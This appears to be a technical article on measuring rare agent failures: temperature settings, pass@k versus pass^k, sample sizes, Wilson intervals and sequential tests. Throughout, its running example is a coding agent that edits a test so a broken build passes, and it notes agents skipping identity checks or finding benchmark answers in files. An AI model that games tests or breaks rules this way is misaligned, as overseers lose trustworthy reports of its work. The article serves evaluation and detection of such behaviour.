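Greedy decoding needs the fewest runs, because one run nearly settles which option is most likely. A developer can also usually get a similar output again while looking for the cause of a failure. If an agent edits the test under greedy decoding, that is a serious result, because the edit came from choosing the most probable token at each step. A greedy pass is much weaker evidence. *Leak@$k$* reports that most evaluations of forgetting still use greedy decoding because it is deterministic and reproducible, but a reproducible result may not represent how the model behaves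 when its outputs are sampled.

Greedy tests may also be misleading for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. An agent stuck in a loop won't edit any tests, so a behavioural grader would pass it for the wrong reason.

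Larsen draws a different conclusion from the same pattern of stability and recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products. Lowering the temperature makes each verdict more predictable and reduces rare failures, but it makes failures more frequent on requests where the model is already more likely to comply than refuse. A team that follows this advice should first check how many such requests there are, then test the product at the new setting.

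### Models that no longer have the setting

Developers can't choose the temperature for many of the leading models. The restriction goes back at least to OpenAI's GPT-5 models of 2025. In *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had asked for a temperature of 0.2 quotes the error message: "Only the default (1) value is supported." Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 later dropped the sampling settings, according to the model-routing company OpenRouter. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

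OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which only some models allow. Anthropic's current *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. Google has deprecated the setting for its two newest Flash models and all later Gemini models.

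| Models | Can users set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No, and some values cause an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the server ignores the value |

Outsiders therefore can't repeat Larsen's experiment on these models at their normal settings. A tester could switch off reasoning on the three OpenAI models in the second row and then use greedy decoding, but most customers use a different configuration for difficult work.

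The Gemini rule is the easiest to overlook because a test suite that still sets the temperature to zero will run without an error. The team may believe that it is using greedy decoding when the model is sampling. If the verdicts then vary, the team may look for a fault in the harness.

Google advises developers who want more deterministic output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message. A rule such as "never edit existing tests" may well lower p by changing the tokens' scores, but the program still draws tokens according to those scores. Adding the rule also changes the system under test, so the rule belongs in the test only if it is also in the product.

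Without a temperature setting, a team can't choose between greedy decoding, a sweep and the deployed setting, and has to sample at whatever setting the provider has fixed. It can still control the reasoning effort, which may also affect the failure rate and so should be recorded with each result. Default effort can differ between models from the same company. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high. If a team switches from one to the other without setting the effort, a change in the failure rate could come from the model, the effort level or both.

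## Passing once in k runs or passing every time: pass@k and pass^k

Once a team has fixed the model, the effort level and the other settings, it can run each test case several times, and then it has to combine the grades. Most published results use one of two measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs pass. For one test case with pass rate q, failure rate p = 1 − q and independent runs,

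pass@k = 1 − p^k

pass^k = q^k

Pass@k and pass^k both equal q when k = 1, and the gap between them widens as k grows. For the coding agent that edits a test in one run in ten, pass@3 is 0.999 and pass^3 is 0.729.

### Where the measures come from

pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translates pseudocode, a line-by-line outline of a program, into working code. Its first choice of program was correct 25.6% of the time. When the system could compile up to 100 candidates and check them against tests, it succeeded 44.7% of the time. *Knowledge Transfer for Pseudo-code Generation from Low Resource Programming Language* (2023) calls this measure "success rate at B", where B is the number of candidates the system may try.

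*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the name pass@k widely known. The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The gain from extra attempts depends heavily on the problem. For three of the paper's examples, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts at each, Codex is almost certain to solve the first two at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the third.

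pass^k is newer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes orders or bookings under the company's written rules, and the grader mainly checks whether the database ends up in the one correct state. Yao and colleagues thought pass@k suited coding, where tests can pick out a working solution, but customer service needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Their best-known result is that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

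### Estimating both from the same runs

Nobody knows q, so a team has to estimate the measures from n runs, of which c passed. One way to estimate pass@k is to run each case exactly k times and see whether anything passed. Chen and colleagues found this too noisy. They drew 200 samples per problem instead, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao and colleagues give the matching formula for the other measure:

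pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If seven of ten runs pass and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three runs. In 35 of them every run passed, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. Only one group consists of the three failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k by putting the observed pass rate straight into its definition is biased, meaning that the estimate is wrong on average. With an observed pass rate of 0.7, this plug-in method gives 0.973 for pass@3 and 0.343 for pass^3. It amounts to drawing k runs from the n with replacement, so the same run can count two or three times. Repeated draws of the same run always have the same result, which makes the runs look more alike than they are. The plug-in estimate is therefore too low on average for pass@k and too high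 for pass^k.

Suppose q is 0.5, so the true value of pass^2 is 0.25, and a team estimates pass^2 from two runs.

| Passes in two runs | Probability | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The formula is unbiased whenever n is at least k. All k runs in a group pass with probability q^k, so the expected share of groups in which every run passes is also q^k.

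The bias affects published figures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, and reports a plug-in estimate of 11.75% for GPT-5.2's pass^20. The model passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, so the unbiased estimate is 44/507, or 8.7%. The difference comes from tasks with a few failures. A task that passed 19 times adds 0.95^20 = 0.36 to the plug-in total and nothing to the unbiased one.

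An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise, especially when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes eight of ten runs, for which the formula puts pass^8 at 2.2%, and interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That interpretation is too literal, because one more pass would have raised the estimate to 20%, two more would have raised it to 100%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. If the agent's true pass rate is 0.8, its true pass^8 is 16.8%, but the most likely result of ten runs is eight passes, which gives an estimate of only 2.2%.

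### What an average hides

Benchmarks usually report pass@k or pass^k averaged over all their test cases, so two models with the same average pass rate can get very different scores. The table compares two invented models.

| | Mean pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case passes 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.973 | 0.343 |
| 70% of cases always pass, the rest never | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

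Real models differ in this way too. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both pass 29% of single runs, but at k = 8, pass^k is 0% for Kimi K3 and 16% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 nearly always completes a core set of tasks, while Kimi K3's successes are spread over more tasks, each of which it completes less often.

GPT-4o's result on τ-bench shows the same thing. If the model had passed every shop task 61% of the time, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. It was 25% because some tasks were much easier than others.

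The 25% is the average chance that eight customers with the *same* request all get the right result. If each customer's request is instead drawn at random from the benchmark, that chance falls to the 2%. The averaged pass^k therefore overstates the chance that a company whose customers want different things will serve k of them in a row correctly.

A small gap between pass@k and pass^k doesn't necessarily mean that a model performs well either, because a model that always fails has no gap. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, the best agent reached 0.111, and retrying a task seldom helped.

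### Which measure answers which question

pass@k fits a user who can check k attempts and keep a good one. The check is essential. As *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) puts it, pass@k "does not select a final response". Chen and colleagues measured how much the selection matters, using a version of Codex with extra training. One attempt solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts and the problem's own tests to choose between them, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the attempt with the highest average token probability, which needs no tests, the figure was 44.5%.

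In the running example, the agent can also make the build pass by editing the test. Suppose that in each attempt it repairs the code with probability 0.6, edits the test with probability 0.1, and leaves the build broken otherwise. Because retrying until the build passes discards the broken builds but not the edited tests, a developer who does this will accept an edited test about 14% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt.

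pass@k also has a use in training. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that a model can already produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently, and further training might make them more common. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns, though, that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the model will do after training.

For an unwanted behaviour, pass@k is the wrong measure. An agent that edits the test in nine runs out of ten has a pass@20 of 88%. (Retry rules have the same flaw, because they use the same formula.) What matters to the people using the agent is the chance of at least one failure in k uses:

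1 − pass^k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Failure rate (p) | 10 uses | 100 uses | 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

So k should be based on how many times the agent is expected to be used, and a benchmark's usual three or eight runs may be far too few. A developer who gives the agent a broken build once a week will do so about 50 times a year. With p = 0.01, there is a 39% chance that the agent edits a test at least once that year. To keep the chance below 5%, p has to be about 0.001 or less.

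For a company with 1,000 such developers, k is 50,000 and at least one edit is practically certain, so the expected number of edits, k × p, is more useful than the probability of at least one. At p = 0.01, that is 500 edits a year. The company may accept this if each edit takes up ten minutes of somebody's time, but if a single failure could delete a customer's database, even the 5% limit is probably too high.

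Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a related distinction between augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, and automation, where nobody does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Objections and replies

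The oldest complaint about pass@k is that almost anything scores well if k is large enough. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) points out that with an unlimited budget, a brute-force search would eventually find every correct program, so all methods' scores approach 1 and the differences between them become less informative. It therefore measures how much extra budget the weaker method needs to match the stronger one. pass^k has the opposite problem. At k = 1,000, an agent that fails 1% of its runs and one that fails 10% both score practically zero.

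This complaint is right about ranking models, and the remedy is to report p, or the whole curve from k = 1 upwards, along with any single value. But the fall towards zero reflects a real risk. An agent that fails once in 100 uses will almost certainly fail at some point in 1,000 uses. The average over a suite approaches the share of cases that the model never fails, which can be above zero and is worth knowing. On *FinancialAuditBench*, GLM-5.2's pass^k barely changes between k = 4 and k = 8.

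Both formulas also assume that runs are independent. Suppose an agent always passes on days when an outside service works and always fails on other days, and the service works on half of all days. The agent's pass rate is 0.5, so pass^3 would be 0.125 if runs were independent. But three runs on the same day either all pass or all fail, so pass^3 for same-day runs is 0.5. A team that does all its runs on one day will estimate it as either 1 or 0, depending on the day. Shared causes like this raise pass^k and lower pass@k, narrowing the gap between them.

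Independence between attempts is even less certain with real customers. A customer who tries again in the same conversation leaves the first failure in the model's input, which may make a second failure more or less likely. Real customers also vary more than simulated ones. In τ-bench, each repeat of a task uses the same customer instructions and starting database, and only the wording of the conversation changes. pass^k is best read as a measure of consistency across repeats of one scenario under test conditions.

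The third objection is that whoever reports the results can choose the measure and the k that make a product look best, because different choices give different but equally correct rankings. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 has the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 is only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single runs and second on pass^20. On *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra scores 44% to Gemini 3.8 Flash's 28% at k = 1, but 13% to Gemini's 18% at k = 8.

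Developers can also choose the temperature, which affects the score. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one small Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of the 100 has to pass. A developer could report the pass@100 score measured at 0.8 and then sell the model set to 0.2.

Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities and pass^k as a pessimistic bound. Reporting both makes selective reporting harder, but for a behavioural test it is more important to choose k before the runs, based on how people will use the product.

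### Alternatives

G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a chosen share of k runs pass, so it covers the range between pass^k and pass@k. With seven passes in ten runs, the estimated chance that at least two of three runs pass is 98/120, or 0.82, compared with 0.292 for all three and 0.992 for at least one. This measure suits a requirement such as politeness, where a team may accept an occasional lapse. It is less suitable for a requirement that the model not edit tests, because two clean runs and one with an edit would count as a success.

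Cover@τ is the share of test cases in a suite whose pass rate is at least τ. For the two invented models with a mean pass rate of 0.7, Cover@0.9 is 0 for the one that passes every case 70% of the time and 0.7 for the other. Cover@τ doesn't depend on k, but it does require a choice of τ, and a case whose true pass rate is near τ can measure above or below it by chance.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1. A ratio of 1 means that a model always repeats its successes. The ratio is 0.49 for the first invented model and 1 for the second. It does not measure how many tasks the model can do, so it needs to be reported with pass@1.

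Bayesian inference, which Facebook uses for its flakiness score, can also estimate pass^k. If we start by assuming that all values of q are equally likely, eight passes in ten runs give an expected pass^8 of 17%, where the unbiased formula gave 2.2%. After ten passes in ten, the Bayesian figure is 58% and the unbiased one is 100%. The Bayesian figures are more believable, and the method also works when k is larger than n, unlike the unbiased formula. That matters for behavioural tests, where k may be in the thousands. However, the answer depends on the starting assumption, especially when there are few runs.

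### How large the gap is now

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability, a score that combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

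Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as "substantial across all models" but gives no figures for it. Readers can calculate them from the group's older results. The original consistency score, defined in Princeton's *Methodology*, was meant to vary continuously from 0 to 1. Because of an error, since corrected, it gave a task 1 if all five runs agreed and 0 if they didn't. One minus the average score is therefore the share of tasks with mixed results, which equals the observed pass@5 minus the observed pass^5.

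The gap between pass@k and pass^k ranges from 23 to 69 percentage points for the 13 agents in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. One agent passed 78.5% of its runs but had mixed results on half its tasks. The gap is 28 to 48 points for the 12 agents in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, although these results date from before the group stopped agents from finding the answers in files and on websites. Princeton's newer *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and a corrected consistency score of 0.829. These numbers are consistent with three runs per task and mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, which would be a gap of 19 points at k = 3.

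The corrected score for a task is (2q − 1)², where q is the observed pass rate. It is 0 for a task that passes half the time and 1 for a task that always passes or always fails. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker, with an accuracy of 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, largely because it fails regularly. An agent that edited the test in every run would also get a perfect score, so a behavioural test needs pass^k or p instead.

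Results for newer models show wide gaps as well. Because the gap grows with k, the rows with different values of k aren't comparable.

| Benchmark | Model | k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 87% | 44% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 87% | 22% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi K3 | 20 | 94% | 18% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 89% | 11% |

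The gap between pass@k and pass^k is already large at three runs. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports pass@3 scores two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 17 engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass^3 among six models and two harnesses, at 78.8%.

Nearly all these figures measure whether agents complete their tasks, so they are of little use for judging how often agents misbehave. Rabanser and colleagues, however, had a language model check the airline transcripts for broken rules, such as wrong charges or skipped identity checks. They keep the result out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time. GPT-5.5 broke no rule in 93.6% of cases. If that rate held for independent customer requests, the chance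 of handling ten without a violation would be 52%.

If models improved to perfect accuracy, the gap between pass@k and pass^k would close, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think current models are far from perfect accuracy. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that for high-stakes work without supervision, reliability would stop being a separate concern at an accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. Over 1,000 independent uses, an agent with 99.9% accuracy has a 37% chance of never failing, compared with 99% for an agent with 99.999% accuracy.

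## How many runs one test case needs

An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time and one that succeeds 99.999% of the time will usually look identical in a test of 30 runs, because both will probably pass every run. The number of runs a team needs depends on the claim it wants to support. Twenty-nine runs are enough to say "if the agent edited tests in one run out of ten, we would have seen it". It can take 200 runs to show that the agent edits tests in less than 15% of runs, and more than 400 to show that a new version edits tests more often than the old one.

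### Enough runs to see a failure

If runs are independent, n runs of a test case with failure rate p all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose a team accepts a chance e of missing the behaviour. It then needs (1 − p)^n to be no larger than e, which gives

n ≥ ln(e) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate (p) | 5% chance of a miss | 2% chance of a miss | 1% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
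| 0.1 | 29 | 38 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 390 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3,911 | 4,603 |

A behaviour that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to detect. Cutting the chance of missing it from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more runs.

By the same formula, a test case with a failure rate of about 3/n has a 5% chance of showing no failures in n runs. Statisticians use this rate as the upper limit after n runs without a failure and call it the rule of three. Twenty runs without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 15%, but not the coding agent's rate of p = 0.1, at which it would complete 20 runs without editing a test 12% of the time.

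*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) builds this kind of calculation into PyTest, a common tool for testing Python programs. The tester writes an ordinary test and chooses the highest acceptable failure rate, p, and the accepted chance of a miss, e. The tool calculates the number of runs, n, and fails the test at the first failed run or passes it if all n runs succeed. For p = 0.01 and e = 0.02, n is 390.

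They derive the number from the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. The set here has two items, a passing run and a failing run. The chance of still lacking one of them after n runs is

(1 − p)^n + p^n

The first term is the chance of seeing no failure and the second is the chance of seeing no pass. With p = 0.01 and n = 390, the second term is 10^−780, so the simple formula also gives 390. The two formulas differ only when p is large. At p = 0.5 and e = 0.05, ProbTest gives six runs instead of five, because it also requires a high chance of seeing a pass.

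In one experiment, researchers tested a program that had learned to cross a slippery frozen lake in a simple game. It had to finish within 100 steps in at least 99.9% of runs. They estimated from 100,000 runs that it exceeded 100 steps 0.2% of the time, twice as often as allowed. ProbTest, using up to 2,995 runs per test, caught the problem in 99% of tests.

Stopping at the first failure also saves many runs when a system fails often. If the coding agent edits the test in one run in ten, a test case that allows up to 390 runs will stop after about ten on average.

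However, Christensen and colleagues describe both verdicts too strongly. They write that if all the runs pass, the property holds with probability 1 − e. But e is the chance that a bad program passes, not the chance that a program that passed is bad. Suppose nine out of ten agents that a team tests each fail in 1% of their runs, and the tenth never fails. An agent that passes 390 runs in a row still has a 15% chance of being one of those that sometimes fail.

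They also write that a failed run shows that the property doesn't hold. That is true if the requirement is that something must never happen. But if the requirement is a failure rate below 1%, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% meets it and still has a 32% chance of failing at least one of 390 runs.

### When failures are too rare to test for

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. Kaur writes about collections of different harmful prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for independent runs of one test case. The method compares two possible failure rates, one unacceptable (p₁) and one acceptable (p₀). After n clean runs, the odds that the unacceptable rate is the true one shrink by the factor

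[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

If p₁ is 1% and p₀ is 0.5%, it takes 138 clean runs to halve the odds and 458 to divide them by ten. Telling these two rates apart is harder than telling 1% from zero, because both allow failures and both make a short series of clean runs fairly likely.

Testing for rarer behaviour soon takes an impractical number of runs. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, 520 clean runs reduce the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate by only 23%. With a budget of 100,000 runs, a clean result can't halve those odds once the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

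A more provocative test case often reduces the number of runs needed. If an unsafe agent fails a scenario 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time, a single clean run is 9 times as likely from the safe agent. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean runs to reach the same ratio. But the scenario has to separate safe agents from unsafe ones, not just make both fail more. If the failure rates are 90% and 85%, even five clean runs are less than 8 times as likely from the safe agent.

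For the coding agent, a provocative scenario might combine a very difficult bug with a deadline. However, p in that scenario is no longer the rate at which ordinary users will see edited tests. A team that needs the ordinary rate still has to measure it, or justify inferring it from the rate in the provocative scenario.

### Comparing the failure rate with a threshold

Many behaviours are acceptable if they are uncommon enough. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj sets a threshold for the true pass rate q and then checks whether the evidence shows that q meets it. If the threshold is 0.85 and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the observed rate of 0.9 is above the threshold, but q may still be below it.

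A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed result. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which includes every value of q that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed pass rate q̂:

|q̂ − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

Solving this for q gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

[q̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Over many tests, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula that uses q̂ instead of q under the first square root, but it is unreliable in the cases that matter for safety tests. For ten passes in ten runs, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0.72 to 1.

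AgentAssay returns "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The table shows recalculated intervals for Bhardwaj's three examples. They differ from the published intervals by up to 0.003, but the verdicts are the same.

| Passes | Wilson interval | Verdict for a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0.786 to 0.957 | Inconclusive |
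| 90 of 100 | 0.826 to 0.945 | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass |

The observed pass rate is 0.9 in every row, so the verdict becomes a pass only because there are more runs. The last case is a narrow pass, since 179 passing runs would have been inconclusive.

With 50 runs and this threshold, the agent needs at least 48 passes for a pass verdict and gets a fail verdict at 37 or fewer. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.9 meets the requirement but has only an 11% chance of a pass verdict, and nearly all of its other results are inconclusive. That may frustrate developers, but 50 runs are often too few to decide when the true rate is close to the threshold, and a forced choice between pass and fail would hide this.

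The method also needs many runs when the threshold is strict. To pass at a threshold of 0.99, an agent needs 381 runs without a failure, compared with 299 under the simple formula. The number is higher mostly because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while the simple formula allowed a 5% chance of a miss.

### Stopping early without cheating

Doing more runs after an inconclusive verdict and checking again raises the chance of a wrong verdict. Suppose a team requires 29 clean runs in a row and starts a new set whenever a run fails, which applies the retry rule to whole sets instead of single runs. An agent with p = 0.1 has a 5% chance of completing any one set, but a 38% chance of completing at least one if the team allows ten attempts.

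Abraham Wald devised a statistical test that lets a team check the results after every run. The team chooses a failure rate that it would clearly accept, such as 0.05, and one that it would clearly reject, such as 0.2. It then calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at the higher rate than at the lower one. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.05 = 4, and each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84.

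For error rates of 5% in each direction, the team stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 or falls to 1/19. Three failures at the start bring the ratio to 64, so the team accepts the higher failure rate. It takes 18 passes at the start to bring the ratio below 1/19, to 0.045, at which point the team accepts the lower failure rate. One failure cancels about eight passes, so an agent with a single failure needs 26 passes instead of 18.

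A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs 50 runs and gives a fail verdict at six or more failures. Wald's test takes around 30 runs on average if p is 0.05 and a little over 20 if p is 0.2. The saving is smaller when p lies between those two values. Our agent with p = 0.1 could get either verdict, and neither would strictly be an error, because the team never decided whether 0.1 was acceptable.

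Bhardwaj also uses Wald's test and gives an example with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.8, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed failure. According to the paper, a fixed test takes 109 runs, while a sequential test averages 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. These figures don't follow from the paper's own formulas, which give 190 runs for the fixed test and 54 for the sequential test in either case. The formula that gives 190 overstates the runs needed here. A fixed test against a known rate needs only about 100, so the sequential test realistically saves nearly half the runs.

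Another approach is to widen the confidence interval so that it stays valid however often the team looks. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval of this kind to decide whether a model's rate of unacceptable answers to one prompt is below a limit. After n runs, the interval extends on both sides of the observed rate by

√(ln(2 × log₂(2n) / d) / 2n)

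where d is the accepted chance of error. Sampling stops once the whole interval is on one side of the limit. The convenience costs a lot at low failure rates. With d = 0.05 and a limit of 0.1, a model needs 296 clean runs, about ten times the 29 of the simple formula. The width of this interval depends only on n, so a clean record doesn't make it any narrower than a mixed one.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling until it has estimated a rate precisely enough, whatever the rate turns out to be. It can stop testing one prompt while it continues with others. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions and ten planned runs per question, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs while changing the overall score by at most 0.022.

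Early stopping is dangerous when the important event is rare, because a tool may stop before it has seen one. If the measured rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether it is narrow enough. The effect is large. Suppose all failure rates are equally likely at first, and the team wants a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. Without the precaution, 81 clean runs are enough. With it, the team needs 416. (The tool starts from a different assumption for individual prompts, so its own numbers would differ.)

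The precaution works only for rates near zero, so a team testing a model that rarely fails gets the extra runs only if it records harmful outputs as 1 and safe outputs as 0. If it records safe outputs as 1, the model's rate is near 100%, and optstop treats it as an ordinary high score. None of the nine trial settings had a rate below 1%, so they didn't test the precaution, which Pilditch checked separately.

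### Detecting that an agent has become worse

A regression test compares two versions, and if the team has to measure both, chance affects both measurements. Suppose a team runs an old and a new version ten times each, and each version fails by editing the test with probability p = 0.1 per run. The new version will have more failures than the old one 34% of the time, even though both are equally likely to fail.

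To plan such a comparison, the team has to choose the smallest fall in pass rate that it wants to detect, the chance of a false alarm, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a fall of that size. With pass rates q₁ before and q₂ after, the number of runs for each version is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

where 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 1.282 to a power of 90%. The false-alarm rate is one-sided, meaning that the team looks only for a fall. For a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, this gives 8.56 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 214 runs per version.

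If the team already knows the old pass rate from thousands of earlier runs, it only has to measure the new version, which takes about 100 runs by a similar formula.

| Pass rate before and after | Runs of the new version, old rate known | Runs of each version, both rates estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 29 | 64 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 101 | 214 |
| 0.9 to 0.85 | 362 | 745 |

Detecting a drop in the pass rate that is half as large takes about three and a half times as many runs. Reusing saved results cuts the number of new runs from 428 to 101, but only if the temperature, the tools and the rest of the set-up have not changed. A hosted model may no longer have its old pass rate if the provider has quietly updated it.

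AgentAssay adds a condition to this comparison to avoid reporting trivial differences. A statistically significant difference gets a fail verdict only if the observed fall is at least as large as the smallest fall the team cares about. Bhardwaj offers a proof that the test still has the planned power, but the proof seems to leave out this condition. If the minimum and the true fall are both 0.1, the observed fall will be smaller than 0.1 about half the time, so the test will detect the regression about half the time instead of the planned 90%. A team that uses this rule should set the minimum well below the fall it wants to catch.

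Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run of a leading agent costs $5 to $15, so testing each change on 50 cases with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. One way to reduce this cost is to use more of the information in each run. AgentAssay can turn the record of a run into a list of numbers describing, for example, which tools the agent used and how its output was structured, and then compare these lists between versions. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while comparing pass rates detected none.

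That is useful as an early warning, but a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a regression. An agent that starts reading the test file before repairing the program will look different but may be doing better work. Someone still has to check whether p has gone up.

Published advice on the number of runs often concerns whole benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of 2% takes nine runs of each agent at 80% power, or 15 at 95% power. Each of those runs covers every problem in the benchmark, so much of the chance variation averages out. Nine runs of a single test case would detect only a very large change.

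### What common verdict rules let through

Few teams run each test case hundreds of times. They are more likely to run it once, three times or ten times and apply a simple rule. The table gives the chance of a pass verdict under five such rules.

| Rule for a pass verdict | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run passes | 99% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| All 3 runs pass | 97% | 73% | 34% | 12.5% |
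| Most of 3 runs pass | 99.97% | 97% | 78% | 50% |
| All 10 runs pass | 90% | 35% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| At most 1 of 10 runs fails | 99.6% | 74% | 15% | 1.1% |

A majority vote over three runs is worse than a single run at catching an agent that edits tests in 10% or 30% of runs. A majority vote helps decide whether p, the probability that the agent edits tests in a given run, is above or below one half, so adding runs makes the vote more likely to pass an agent with p = 0.1. Larsen's sample-size table has the same limitation, because it measures agreement with a majority.

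Requiring all three runs to pass and allowing one failure in ten give almost the same result at p = 0.1. But the ten-run rule passes fewer agents with p = 0.3 and fails fewer with p = 0.01. A team that can do ten runs can therefore separate good agents from bad ones more reliably, and can use this either to catch more bad agents or to reduce false alarms.

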